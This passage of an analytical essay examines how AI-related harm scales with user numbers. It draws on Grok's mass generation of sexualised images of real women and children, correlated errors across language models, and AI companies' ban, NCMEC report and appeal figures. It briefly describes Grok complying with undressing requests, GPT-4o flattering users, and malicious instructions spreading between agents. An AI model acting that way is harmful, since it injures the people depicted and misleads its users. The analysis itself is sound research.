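Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. In late 2025, anyone on X could ask Grok's account to alter a photograph, and the account would post the result publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before December 31. That day, Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Over the nine days to January 8, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many. Many of the requests were to undress women and children in real photographs.

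X's existing users all had the same tool and could see and copy one another's requests. The number of users did not grow fourteenfold in nine days, so an exponent fitted to harm and user numbers over those weeks would be meaningless.

Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. Conger and colleagues made one estimate for the New York Times. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, produced the most widely quoted figure. AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, published the third estimate in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

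| Estimate | Images examined | Period | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | January 1–7 | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million out of 4.4 million |
| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000 | December 29 – January 8 | 65% were sexualised images of men, women or children, or about 3 million out of 4.6 million |
| AI Forensics | About 20,000 | December 25 – January 1 | 53% showed people in minimal attire, 81% of them women |

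CCDH's arithmetic is sound. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH's sample contained 12,995 sexualised images, including 101 that probably showed children. Scaled up, these counts become 3,002,712 and 23,338. Chance variation in a sample of this size is only about 30,000 either way (about 1%) for the total, but about 4,500 either way (about 20%) for the images of children.

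According to Red Hot Cyber, CCDH sorted the images with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which had an F1 score of 95%. (F1 combines the share of flagged images that belong in the category with the share of images in the category that the model flags.) A classifier with that score could overcount or undercount by about 10%, so the true total could be between 2.7 million and 3.3 million. CCDH's staff checked the images of children by hand, which removes false alarms but doesn't recover images the model missed.

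The definition matters more than either kind of error. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that CCDH counted photorealistic images of people in underwear or swimwear as well as more explicit ones, and did not look at the prompts. Its total therefore includes pictures of invented people and of people who had agreed, and Musk's own bikini picture would count. Three million is a fair estimate of sexualised images, but not of victims. Different definitions also account for part of the gap between the three estimates. If we count only women, AI Forensics' figure falls to about 43%, close to the Times's 41%.

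### Algorithmic monoculture

Failures can also be correlated across organisations. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if every farmer plants the same crop. The paper shows that a shared algorithm can do damage even without such a shock.

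In their model, two companies, in random order, each hire one person from the same applicants. Each company can rank the applicants itself or use a more accurate algorithm that is also available to its rival. As an invented example, suppose three applicants are worth 10, 5 and 0 to an employer. Each company's own reviewer ranks them correctly 80% of the time and otherwise moves the best one to the bottom. The algorithm makes the same mistake 7% of the time.

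Both companies miss the best applicant in 7% of cases if they use the algorithm, but in only 4% if they use their own reviewers, because then both reviewers have to err. The combined value of the two people hired averages 14.3 with the algorithm and 14.6 without it. Yet each company does better by adopting the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both adopt it and end up worse off. In this example, the effect disappears if the algorithm is right more than 96% of the time.

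Applicants, by contrast, worry that every employer will reject the same people. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures this by dividing the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. If three employers each wrongly reject 10% of applicants and their errors are independent, 0.1% of applicants would be wrongly rejected by all three. If the actual share is 2%, the ratio is 20.

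Bommasani and colleagues expected the ratio to rise when systems share components, but their experiments only partly confirmed this. Training the systems on the same data reliably raised the ratio, but building them on the same general-purpose model had mixed effects, which depended on how developers adapted the model to each task.

Using models from different companies does not make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing. Some agreement is expected because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, but more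 accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies.

Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain and colleagues had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three judges together were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

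These correlations describe different models answering the same question, whereas the *r* in the variance formula describes different people using one service, usually to ask different things. The correlations still suggest that spreading users across several companies would reduce correlated failures by less than one might hope.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If every employer had used the same model, 75% of applicants would have gotten no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none, so using a variety of models made a large difference despite their common errors. If employers had picked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have gotten none. But some applicants really were a poor fit, and good independent reviewers would have turned many of them down too.

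Other theorists are less worried. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on how much overall value a hiring market can lose in this way and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the analogy with farming is hasty. It accepts that a variety of algorithms provides more information, as long as the single algorithm is no better than each of the alternatives. Organisations often converge on one system because they think it is better, so this condition may not hold. Kim and colleagues also cite work by Peng and Garg arguing that monoculture can help applicants on average, because those who get offers get several and can choose among them.

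### When damage rises faster than the number of failures

Ten rejections can ruin one applicant's year but may do little lasting harm if spread across ten applicants. In cases like this, the average damage depends on how failures cluster, so the linear baseline no longer estimates harm correctly, even if it correctly predicts the number of failures.

Limited capacity in the institutions that deal with the consequences can create the same effect. Suppose a hospital system, a court or a security team can handle 1,500 cases a day, and only cases beyond that number lead to serious harm. If failures are independent and average 1,000 a day, they almost never exceed that capacity. If there are instead 900 failures on most days and 11,000 on one day in a hundred, 9,500 cases go unhandled on the bad day, an average of 95 a day. A service a tenth the size would have 1,100 failures on its bad day, all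 within capacity. Tenfold growth would therefore raise serious harm from zero to an average of 95 cases a day, unless the institution's capacity grew as well.

This argument rests on arithmetic, and neither the GPT-4o case nor the Grok case shows a hospital or court being overloaded. The evidence on safety teams is a little better. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. She compares this with a marketing firm's estimate of 83.5 million monthly users. At the height of the surge, Grok was posting nearly 500,000 images a day. Three people each checking one image a second for eight hours would review about 86,000. The team therefore could not have reviewed all the images by hand, but that doesn't prove that overload delayed the response,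 because the company could have switched the feature off without reviewing any of them.

Regulators have been slow, though not necessarily because of the number of images. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened a case against X on January 12, 2026. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the case was still open in mid-October, when the regulator narrowed it to illegal content so that it could make progress. Vergnolle's article, from December 3, says the outcome of the European Commission's investigation was still to come. One investigation can cover three thousand images or three million, so the work of investigating need not grow with the harm.

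### Interactions between agents

If AI agents interact with one another, harm could grow faster than the number of agents. A group of *n* agents contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is about 500,000 for a thousand agents and 500 billion for a million. If every pair had the same small chance of a harmful interaction, ten times as many agents would lead to about a hundred times as much harm, so harm would scale with an exponent of 2.

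Most of those pairs will never interact. If each agent deals with about ten others regardless of population size, the number of active pairs is 5*n* and the exponent returns to 1. The exponent therefore depends on how the number of contacts per agent changes as the population grows. People in larger cities do have more contacts, yet even the disputed exponent for crime in US cities is only 1.16.

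The scaling exponent for contagion could get closer to 2 even if each agent meets only some of the others. Suppose one agent in 10 million picks up a malicious instruction each day and passes it on, and each outbreak eventually reaches a tenth of all agents. With a million agents, there is an outbreak every ten days that affects 100,000 agents, or 10,000 a day on average. With 10 million agents, there is an outbreak every day that affects a million. The average rises a hundredfold because outbreaks are ten times as frequent and each affects ten times as many agents, as also happens when attackers share weaknesses.

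Both calculations describe what could happen, and neither uses a measured rate of harm between agents. Researchers have documented a narrower problem. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade another's answers, it marked wrong answers as correct whenever it made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself. An agent that checks another agent's work could miss errors in the same way, especially if both run on the same model.

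### Central fixes and staged rollouts

Because users share the same system, a repair can reach all of them, just as a fault can. OpenAI's change to GPT-4o's instructions took effect within days of the release, and no user had to install anything. AI Forensics found in its update, *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), that the share of Grok images on X showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by January 13–14.

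A large user base may help a company notice a fault sooner. Suppose a fault harms one user in 1,000 each day, one in 100 of those harmed complains, and the company reacts after 100 complaints. By then the fault has harmed 10,000 people, whatever the size of the service. A service with a million users takes ten days to reach that point, and one with a billion takes about 14 minutes. If the repair then takes a day, the fault harms another 1,000 people on the small service and another million on the large one. In this example, a thousandfold increase in users multiplies the total harm by about 92, so harm grows roughly as the number of users raised to the power 0.65.

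Neither company did that well. Many of ChatGPT's users liked the flattering model, so their ratings gave OpenAI little warning. Grok's images were public from the start, and women were complaining about them by January 5, but X left the feature open to everyone until January 8 (January 9 in some accounts), when it limited image creation to paying users. Conger and colleagues report that this limit alone greatly reduced the number of images. On January 14, X said it had stopped all users, including paying ones, from using the Grok account to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, reports that X also promised to block the generation of such images in countries where they are illegal.

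A central fix works only where the company applies it. AI Forensics found that Grok's own app and website still produced far more explicit images than the account on X, including full nudity. Images made before a fix can also remain online. Engadget reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on January 15. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that sexualised deepfakes were still on the platform.

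Staged rollouts, in which a company gives an update to a few users first, limit the damage a fault does before anyone notices it. If OpenAI had given the April update to 1% of users for the first four days, it would have reached at most about 5 million people instead of up to 500 million. It would have reduced correlation between users even more, because only one pair of users in 10,000 would both have had the new version.

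But OpenAI had already A/B tested the update on a small group, and the results encouraged it to go ahead. A staged rollout works only if the company measures the right thing at each stage and is willing to stop. The changes OpenAI promised mostly address these two conditions. The company said it would add tests for flattery to its release process, let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and give more weight to expert testers' impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates before everyone else, but they may be a poor sample, since people who sign up to test a chatbot are probably not the ones most likely to be harmed by it.

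## What company enforcement figures show about growth

AI companies rarely publish how much harm their users do, but some publish how often they act against misuse. Anthropic counts the accounts it bans, and both Anthropic and OpenAI count what they send to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for reports of suspected child sexual exploitation. Comparing the growth in these counts with the growth in users is an unreliable way to measure how harm scales. For OpenAI, it gives a scaling exponent above 3 in one year and roughly 1 in the next. The relationship between harm and user numbers is unlikely to have changed so abruptly, and the companies suggest other causes in their notes.

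### Bans and reports since 2024

Anthropic updates its figures every six months on its Transparency Hub. The earliest ban figures cover the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), and the latest cover the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

| Half-year | Accounts banned | Appeals | Successful appeals | Sent to NCMEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 421 pieces of content |
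| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 613 pieces of content |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 5,005 pieces of content |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 15,079 reports |

The unit in the last column changes in 2026, so the apparent tripling between the last two rows is only a rough guide. One report can contain several pieces of content, each a single file such as an image or video.

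OpenAI's series counts CyberTipline reports, which companies file with NCMEC. The 2024 figures come from an OpenAI letter on US Senator Jeanne Shaheen's website, the 2025 figures from an OpenAI child safety report, and the latest figures from the company's *Trust & transparency* web page. The table compares the first half of each year to avoid seasonal effects.

| Half-year | CyberTipline reports | Pieces of content |
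|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 |
| January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 |
| January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 |

### The exponent for OpenAI's reports

OpenAI announces user numbers for single weeks at irregular intervals, so the exponent depends partly on which weeks one compares.

In August 2025 OpenAI said ChatGPT was about to reach 700 million weekly users, more than four times as many as a year earlier, according to Newsio's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025). But Roth's *ChatGPT’s weekly users have doubled in less than a year* reported 200 million in August 2024, which would make the growth about 3.5-fold.

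The growth estimate for the second year depends more on the choice of weeks. ChatGPT had just under a billion weekly users in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). That is about 1.4 times as many as in July 2025. But weekly users grew 1.8-fold between March 2025, when there were 500 million, and late February 2026, when there were 900 million, according to CTV News.

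| Interval | Growth in reports | Growth in weekly users | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 to first half of 2025 | 79-fold | 3.5-fold to 4-fold | 3.2 to 3.5 |
| First half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | 1.7-fold | 1.4-fold to 1.8-fold | 0.9 to 1.5 |

The first exponent is far above 1 for any reasonable estimate of user numbers. Even if ChatGPT still had 100 million users in early 2024 and had grown fivefold by March 2025, the exponent would be 2.7. It is about 2.5 when measured against daily messages, which rose nearly sixfold between June 2024 and July 2025. The second exponent is close to 1, but the user figures are too rough to tell whether it is above or below 1. OpenAI's reports also cover all its platforms, while the user figures cover only ChatGPT.

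The second year's figures don't support a forecast based only on the two end points of the whole period. Those points give an exponent of about 3, at which another doubling of ChatGPT's users would bring eight times as many reports, or about a million every six months.

### How reports can grow faster than abuse

The number of reports is the number of abusive incidents multiplied by the average number of reports a company files per incident. That average is below 1 if the company misses most incidents, and it can exceed 1 if the company reports the same incident repeatedly. Taking logarithms splits the measured exponent into two parts:

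measured exponent = exponent of harm + ln(growth in reports per incident) / ln(growth in users)

If abuse on OpenAI's services grew in proportion to users between early 2024 and early 2025, the exponent of harm was 1 and incidents rose fourfold, as users did. The company would then have had to file about 20 times as many reports per incident to produce the 79-fold rise in reports. The published figures already account for part of that 20-fold increase.

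In the first half of 2024, OpenAI sent NCMEC an average of 3.4 pieces of content per report. A year later the average was almost exactly one. Pieces of content rose only 23-fold while reports rose 79-fold, so the exponent would be about 2.3 if calculated from pieces instead of 3.2 from reports. The drop in pieces per report accounts for a factor of about 3.5 out of the factor of 20, leaving a factor of nearly 6.

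According to *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025), OpenAI explained the rest by saying that it had invested in its capacity to review and act on reports, that more of its products accepted image uploads, and that more people used them. Extra review capacity increases the number of reports even if abuse does not increase. Image uploads may have increased abuse itself, because nobody can send an illegal photograph to a chatbot that accepts only text. But that increase would have come from the new feature, even if the number of users had stayed the same.

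A new feature also affects the growth figures only temporarily. If a company adds image uploads between two half-years, the count jumps once. Later comparisons include the feature in both periods, so the measured exponent can fall back towards 1. OpenAI's two exponents fit this pattern, but better reviewing could also explain some or all of it.

The child safety report also warns that OpenAI may file several reports about the same user or file, and that it files supplementary ones when it learns more about a serious case. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* found that only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that companies submitted in 2025 were unique. Pictures of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions over 20 years. Reports can therefore rise because old files reach a new service, and although their spread still harms the people in them, it doesn't mean that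 more children have been abused.

Some of OpenAI's reports are about abuse material it finds in the data it collects to train its models, not about its users. These reports can explain only a small part of the total, since NCMEC received just over 12,000 of that kind in 2025 from all companies other than Amazon.

### Changes in the law and in counting

*Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024), a study of 15 technology companies and two non-profits, explains that US companies have no duty to search for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) but must report it once they know about it. A company that searches harder will therefore file more reports. Facebook filed 17.8 million reports in 2023 and Apple filed 267, according to NCMEC's *2023 CyberTipline Reports by Electronic Service Providers (ESP)* (2024). Facebook's count is about 67,000 times Apple's, and although the two companies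 offer different services, the amount of abuse on them is unlikely to differ by that much. OpenAI filed 329 reports that year and Anthropic filed one.

In 2024, a US law called the REPORT Act also widened companies' legal duty to report CSAM to include the online enticement of children and child sex trafficking. Reports of child sex trafficking from online platforms rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, a twelvefold increase that NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) attributes directly to the new law. The law probably had a much smaller effect on AI companies, because NCMEC counted only about 3,000 reports in 2025 under "other forms" of exploitation with AI, the category that includes grooming by chat.

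Counting rules can also push totals down. In its summary of 2024, NCMEC described a new "bundling" feature that lets platforms combine incidents linked to one viral event into fewer reports. It said reports had fallen even after allowing for bundling, because some platforms were reporting less and encryption hid more material from them. The CyberTipline received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 21.3 million in 2025, but this two-fifths drop is not a reliable measure of the change in online child exploitation. NCMEC says the 2024 decline was not due to a fall in exploitation.

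### Amazon's million reports

Amazon's figures are the clearest case of a surge in AI-related reports that had nothing to do with users. In 2025 Amazon filed 1,098,047 CyberTipline reports about images and videos it found on the public web while scanning material to train its AI models. Human reviewers later found that 99.6% of the files were false positives. Amazon confirmed 4,376 as CSAM and retracted the rest.

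In July 2025 the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024, and described a flood of AI-generated abuse images. About 380,000 of those reports came from Amazon, which told Bloomberg in January 2026 that none of its reports had involved AI-generated material. Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, traces the public's misunderstanding to a single "Generative AI" checkbox on the reporting form, which companies tick for AI-generated images, text requests, known images that users upload with a prompt, and images found in training data.

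NCMEC now breaks down the reports it receives that have some connection to generative AI. Of the 1.5 million in 2025, 1.1 million came from Amazon. More than 182,000 involved people who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated CSAM, including about 145,000 reports of people using AI tools to alter existing abuse files. Another 133,000 contained too little information for NCMEC to tell how AI was involved. The categories are much more useful than the total, because a rise in attempts to create new images requires a different response from a rise in matches to old ones.

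Amazon's error shows how misleading it can be to compare report totals between companies or add them together. It doesn't imply that OpenAI's reports are equally unreliable. OpenAI says trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations in context.

### Anthropic's 11.4 million bans

Anthropic's bans fell by 37% in the first half of 2025, doubled in the next half-year, and then rose almost eightfold. The Transparency Hub doesn't include user numbers for comparison. If, for illustration, the number of Claude users doubled every six months, the exponents relating bans to users would be −0.7, 1.1 and 3.0 for the three intervals. For all three to equal 1, the number of users would have had to fall by more than a third in early 2025 and rise almost eightfold in early 2026.

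The child safety figures and the ban figures cover the same periods, and so the same growth in users, but they moved differently. The number of pieces of content Anthropic sent to NCMEC rose by 46% in the half-year when bans fell by 37%, and rose eightfold in the half-year when bans doubled. Different kinds of misuse may scale differently, but changes this large and irregular probably have more to do with what Anthropic looked for and how it looked.

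Its notes support this. Anthropic's August 2025 update described only hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each uploaded file with a list of fingerprints of known CSAM. By Anthropic's January 2026 update, the company was also using classifiers, models that label content as violating a rule or not, which can find images that nobody has catalogued yet. The latest update breaks down the results:

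| Method or kind of case | Reports, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hash matching | 12,614 |
| Classifier for new material | 2,018 |
| Grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent risk to a child | 193 |
| Not in any listed category | 254 |
| Total | 15,079 |

The new classifier produced only 13% of the reports, so it explains little of the increase. Hash matching alone produced about 20 times the first-half 2025 total, if we ignore the change of unit. More people may have uploaded known CSAM, or Anthropic may have checked more of its products or used a longer list of hashes. NCMEC was sharing more than 12 million hashes with companies at the end of 2025.

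Anthropic's count of account bans may now include more kinds of violations. In the notes to the first two updates, Anthropic described bans for breaking its Usage Policy, the rules on what people may do with Claude. Since January 2026, it has also mentioned the terms of service and the Supported Region Policy, which limits the countries where people may use Claude. A person who signs in from an unsupported country can lose an account without having asked for anything dangerous. Anthropic may have counted some of these bans earlier without mentioning them, and it doesn't say how many of the 11.4 million bans were for this reason.

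Many of the banned accounts may also have belonged to a few people. OpenAI warns that some people it bans come back with new accounts, and its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that a ban can extend to a user's other accounts. A fraudster who automates registration could have thousands. If ten such operations each registered 500,000 Claude accounts, banning those accounts would add 5 million to the total but stop only ten groups. A company that blocked the same operations at registration would have no bans to count, although it would have protected its service better.

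The total therefore can't be used to estimate how many people misuse Claude or how much damage they do. The 832 banned accounts that Anthropic has described in most detail, in the study by Guru and colleagues, make up less than 0.1% of its bans over the same period.

### What the appeals reveal

Appeals offer some evidence about who received the extra bans, and whether Anthropic was right to ban them.

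| Half-year | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded | Successful appeals per 1,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 3.3 | 4.2% | 1.4 |
| January–June 2025 | 5.1 | 2.9% | 1.4 |
| July–December 2025 | 3.6 | 3.3% | 1.2 |
| January–June 2026 | 3.5 | 10.6% | 3.7 |

The number of appeals per ban hardly changed as bans increased in 2026. It would probably have dropped sharply if nearly all the additional bans had fallen on automated accounts that nobody cared about. This suggests that many of the newly banned accounts belonged to people who wanted them back, though it's possible that appealing became easier or that the owners of fake accounts automated their appeals.

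The share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. Successful appeals rose almost 25-fold, while bans rose almost eightfold. Anthropic reversed ten times as many bans in the first half of 2026 as in the previous 18 months combined. The most worrying explanation is that Anthropic became less accurate as it banned more people. The mix of bans could also have changed. Someone banned for apparently living in an unsupported country may be able to clear up the mistake more easily than someone accused of writing malware. Or reviewers may have become more careful, or more lenient, and reversed bans they would previously have upheld.

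People who believe they have done nothing wrong have more reason to appeal, so appealed bans probably include a higher share of mistakes than bans as a whole. The 10.6% success rate for appeals therefore does not mean that one ban in ten was wrong. Dividing successful appeals by all bans gives 0.37%, but that is too low if some wrongly banned people never appealed or lost their appeals.

Even if every successful appeal corrected a real mistake and reviewers caught every mistake brought to them, any estimate of wrongful bans would depend heavily on how many wrongly banned users appeal.

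| Share of wrongly banned users who appeal | Implied wrongful bans, January–June 2026 | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84,000 | 0.7% |
| 10% | 420,000 | 3.7% |
| 3.5%, the same as for all bans | 1.2 million | 10.6% |

The first row would be a respectable error rate and the last a poor one, and the published figures are consistent with both. Anthropic could find out by having reviewers who don't know the original decision re-examine a random sample of several thousand banned accounts, including ones whose owners never appealed. This sample still wouldn't include people Anthropic should have banned but didn't.

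### Measuring prevalence with random samples

Social media companies faced the same problem and developed a different kind of measure. Meta estimates the prevalence of rule-breaking posts on Facebook and Instagram, meaning the share of all content views that were views of posts that broke a given rule. It takes a random sample of views and has reviewers label the content. YouTube estimates a similar figure for its videos, called the violative view rate. Both samples can include content that the company's filters missed, so a better filter doesn't automatically make the problem look bigger. If the filter works, the estimate falls because fewer people see the rule-breaking content.

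These measures have limits too. A company that relaxes its rules will lower its prevalence even if the posts stay the same, and reviewers can disagree about what breaks a rule. Prevalence also gives a mildly insulting post and an incitement to murder equal weight if they break the same rule and get the same number of views. Still, prevalence has a denominator, unlike a count of bans.

A chatbot's replies usually have only one reader, so conversations would be a more natural unit than views. If a company knows the prevalence of a kind of misuse in two periods, it can calculate the exponent directly:

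exponent = 1 + ln(growth in prevalence) / ln(growth in conversations)

If prevalence stays the same as conversations increase, the exponent is 1. If conversations double and prevalence rises from 0.10% to 0.115%, the exponent is 1.2. Samples of 400,000 conversations from before and after the doubling would contain about 400 and 460 violations, a difference only just larger than chance would usually produce. Detecting such a small departure from linear growth therefore takes a large sample, but Anthropic and OpenAI researchers have each used models to grade more than a million conversations for other purposes.

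A company could reduce the amount of human work by sampling flagged and unflagged conversations separately. Suppose a service has a billion conversations in a half-year and its filters flag 5 million of them:

1. Reviewers read a random 10,000 of the flagged conversations and find 1,000 real violations. Scaled up, that is 500,000.
2. They read a random 50,000 of the remaining 995 million and find 10. Scaled up, that is about 200,000.
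3. Adding the two gives 700,000 violations, or a prevalence of 0.07%.

The second step estimates the number of missed violations, which enforcement reports leave out. This estimate is less certain than the first step's figure because a count of ten could easily have been five or eighteen, so the true number could be anywhere from about 100,000 to 370,000. Reviewing more unflagged conversations would narrow that range.

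Now suppose the filters improve in the next half-year and catch 90% of violations instead of about 71%, while the true number stays at 700,000. The number caught rises from 500,000 to 630,000. An enforcement report would show 26% more violations, but a repeated sample would show no change on average.

AI companies can produce prevalence estimates. OpenAI published estimates of how many of its users were in distress in October 2025, and Sharma and colleagues estimated the share of conversations that were disempowering. To measure growth, companies would need to repeat the sampling and adjust for any change in method.

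Misuse is in some ways harder to sample than distress. An attacker can split a task into innocent-looking requests across several accounts, so a reviewer who reads one conversation may see nothing wrong. Random samples will also almost never include the few sophisticated groups that could do the most damage. Sampling suits common abuses such as scams and sexual images, but finding rare, dangerous attackers still takes investigators who follow particular leads.

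### OpenAI's promised safety report

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, covering violence prevention and other safety issues. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). OpenAI said the report would describe how effective its safeguards are and include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but it didn't commit to any particular metric.

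The only figure in the announcement is that OpenAI referred more than 200 cases to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo points out that OpenAI gave no comparable figure for an earlier quarter and didn't say how many users or conversations the cases came from. Even with an earlier figure, a rise could have several causes. OpenAI refers a case when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people, and its criteria are flexible enough to include users who never mention a target or a date. If its reviewers became more cautious after a widely reported attack, referrals would rise even if users made no more threats than before.

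New safeguards will complicate the counts further. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will soon be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. OpenAI planned to introduce these measures in the weeks after the announcement, so the first report may cover only a month or two of them and the second a full six months. The number of ended chats could then rise severalfold between the two reports even if users' behaviour doesn't change. Child safety figures could jump as well. OpenAI released a new CSAM detection tool in November, described in its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, and may find more CSAM if it uses the tool on its own services.

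OpenAI could avoid much of this confusion by grading random samples of conversations for signs of planned violence, one from July to December 2026 and another from the following half-year. The second report, due around mid-2027, could then include an exponent based on what users did instead of how often OpenAI acted.

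## The cost and accuracy of moderation at large scale

Every ban in a company's enforcement figures follows a series of checks. Some of these checks cost about the same for a thousand users as for a billion, while others need more computing or staff as the number of messages grows. The checks also produce errors, and on a large service even a tiny error rate affects many people.

### From message to ban

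If someone asks ChatGPT for help hurting a former colleague, the first safeguard is the model itself, which OpenAI trains to refuse such requests. That training costs the same no matter how many people use the model, and a refusal costs no more to generate than an answer.

OpenAI described the later steps in April 2026. Automated systems, including classifiers and reasoning models, flag possible violations. Trained staff read the flagged content and the surrounding conversation, then ban the user, dismiss the case or refer it for deeper investigation. Banned users can appeal. In the most serious cases, the company notifies the police.

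Some moderation steps need no staff. OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report*, which covers most of 2024, describes software that tracks each account's violations and sends warnings automatically. (The DSA is the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms.) By contrast, a person checks each suspected child abuse image before OpenAI reports it to NCMEC.

| Step | Fixed cost | What the running cost grows with |
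|---|---|---|
| Refusal by the model | Training and testing each new model | Almost nothing |
| Automated classifier | Building it | All messages |
| Second, costlier check | Building it | Messages that the classifier flags |
| Human review | Writing rules and training staff | Cases that remain after the automated checks |
| Warning or ban | Software | Almost nothing |
| Appeal | A procedure and an appeal form | Bans that users contest |
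| Police referral | Experts and contacts with police | Cases that suggest serious violence |

If the mix of users stays the same, the numbers of flagged cases, appeals and referrals all rise in proportion to the number of messages. Scanning a message by computer can cost a tiny fraction of a cent, while investigating a single case is far more expensive because it may take an investigator days.

### Why most flags can be wrong

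Suppose a service handles 2.5 billion messages a day, as ChatGPT did in mid-2025, and one in 100,000 breaks the rules. That is 25,000 violations a day. A classifier that catches 99% of them flags 24,750. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages, it flags another 2.5 million. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that are violations, is about 1%.

The number of messages does not appear in the formula for precision:

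precision = (*v* × *c*) / (*v* × *c* + (1 − *v*) × *f*)

Here *v* is the share of messages that break the rules, *c* is the share of violations the classifier catches, and *f* is its false positive rate. The next table shows results for the same classifier on services of three sizes, assuming that a reviewer spends two minutes on each flagged message and reviews 180 a day.

| Messages a day | Violations caught | Harmless messages flagged | Precision | Reviewers needed each day |
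|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 25 | 2,500 | 1% | 14 |
| 250 million | 2,475 | 250,000 | 1% | 1,400 |
| 2.5 billion | 24,750 | 2.5 million | 1% | 14,000 |

Reviewing is equally frustrating at the smallest and largest services, with about 99 false alarms for every real violation. But the largest service needs 14,000 reviewers, which is far harder to hire than the 14 needed at the smallest.

An individual user's risk of a false alarm doesn't depend on the size of the service either. Someone who sends 26 messages a week, the ChatGPT average in mid-2025, sends about 1,350 a year. If false alarms occur at random, that person has a 74% chance of at least one a year. A company of any size that automatically banned everyone this classifier flagged would therefore soon ban most of its users.

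### What a second check changes

A company can avoid most of this by sending flagged messages to a slower, more accurate model before any person sees them. Suppose that model recognises 95% of the real violations it receives and clears 99% of the false alarms. It processes only one message in a thousand, so it can cost hundreds of times as much per message as the classifier and still cost less in total.

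| Automated checks, at 2.5 billion messages a day | Violations sent to reviewers | Harmless messages sent to reviewers | Precision | Reviewers needed each day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 24,750 | 2.5 million | 1% | 14,000 |
| Classifier, then a model that clears 99% of false alarms | 23,500 | 25,000 | 48% | 270 |
| Classifier, then a model that clears 90% of false alarms | 23,500 | 250,000 | 9% | 1,500 |

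However, the system now misses about 1,500 violations a day instead of 250. The last row may be more realistic than the one above it, because if the classifier wrongly flags a crime novelist's question, a second model is likely to flag it too, especially if the company trained both on similar examples.

Reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly confirm 2% of the 25,000 false alarms in the middle row, the company punishes 500 innocent users a day, or about 180,000 a year. A service a thousandth of the size, with equally careful reviewers, would punish about 180 a year.

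Some of those users will appeal. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* lists 398,000 appeals for the first half of 2026. At ten minutes each, they would occupy more than 70 full-time reviewers over that period.

### The measured cost of Anthropic's classifiers

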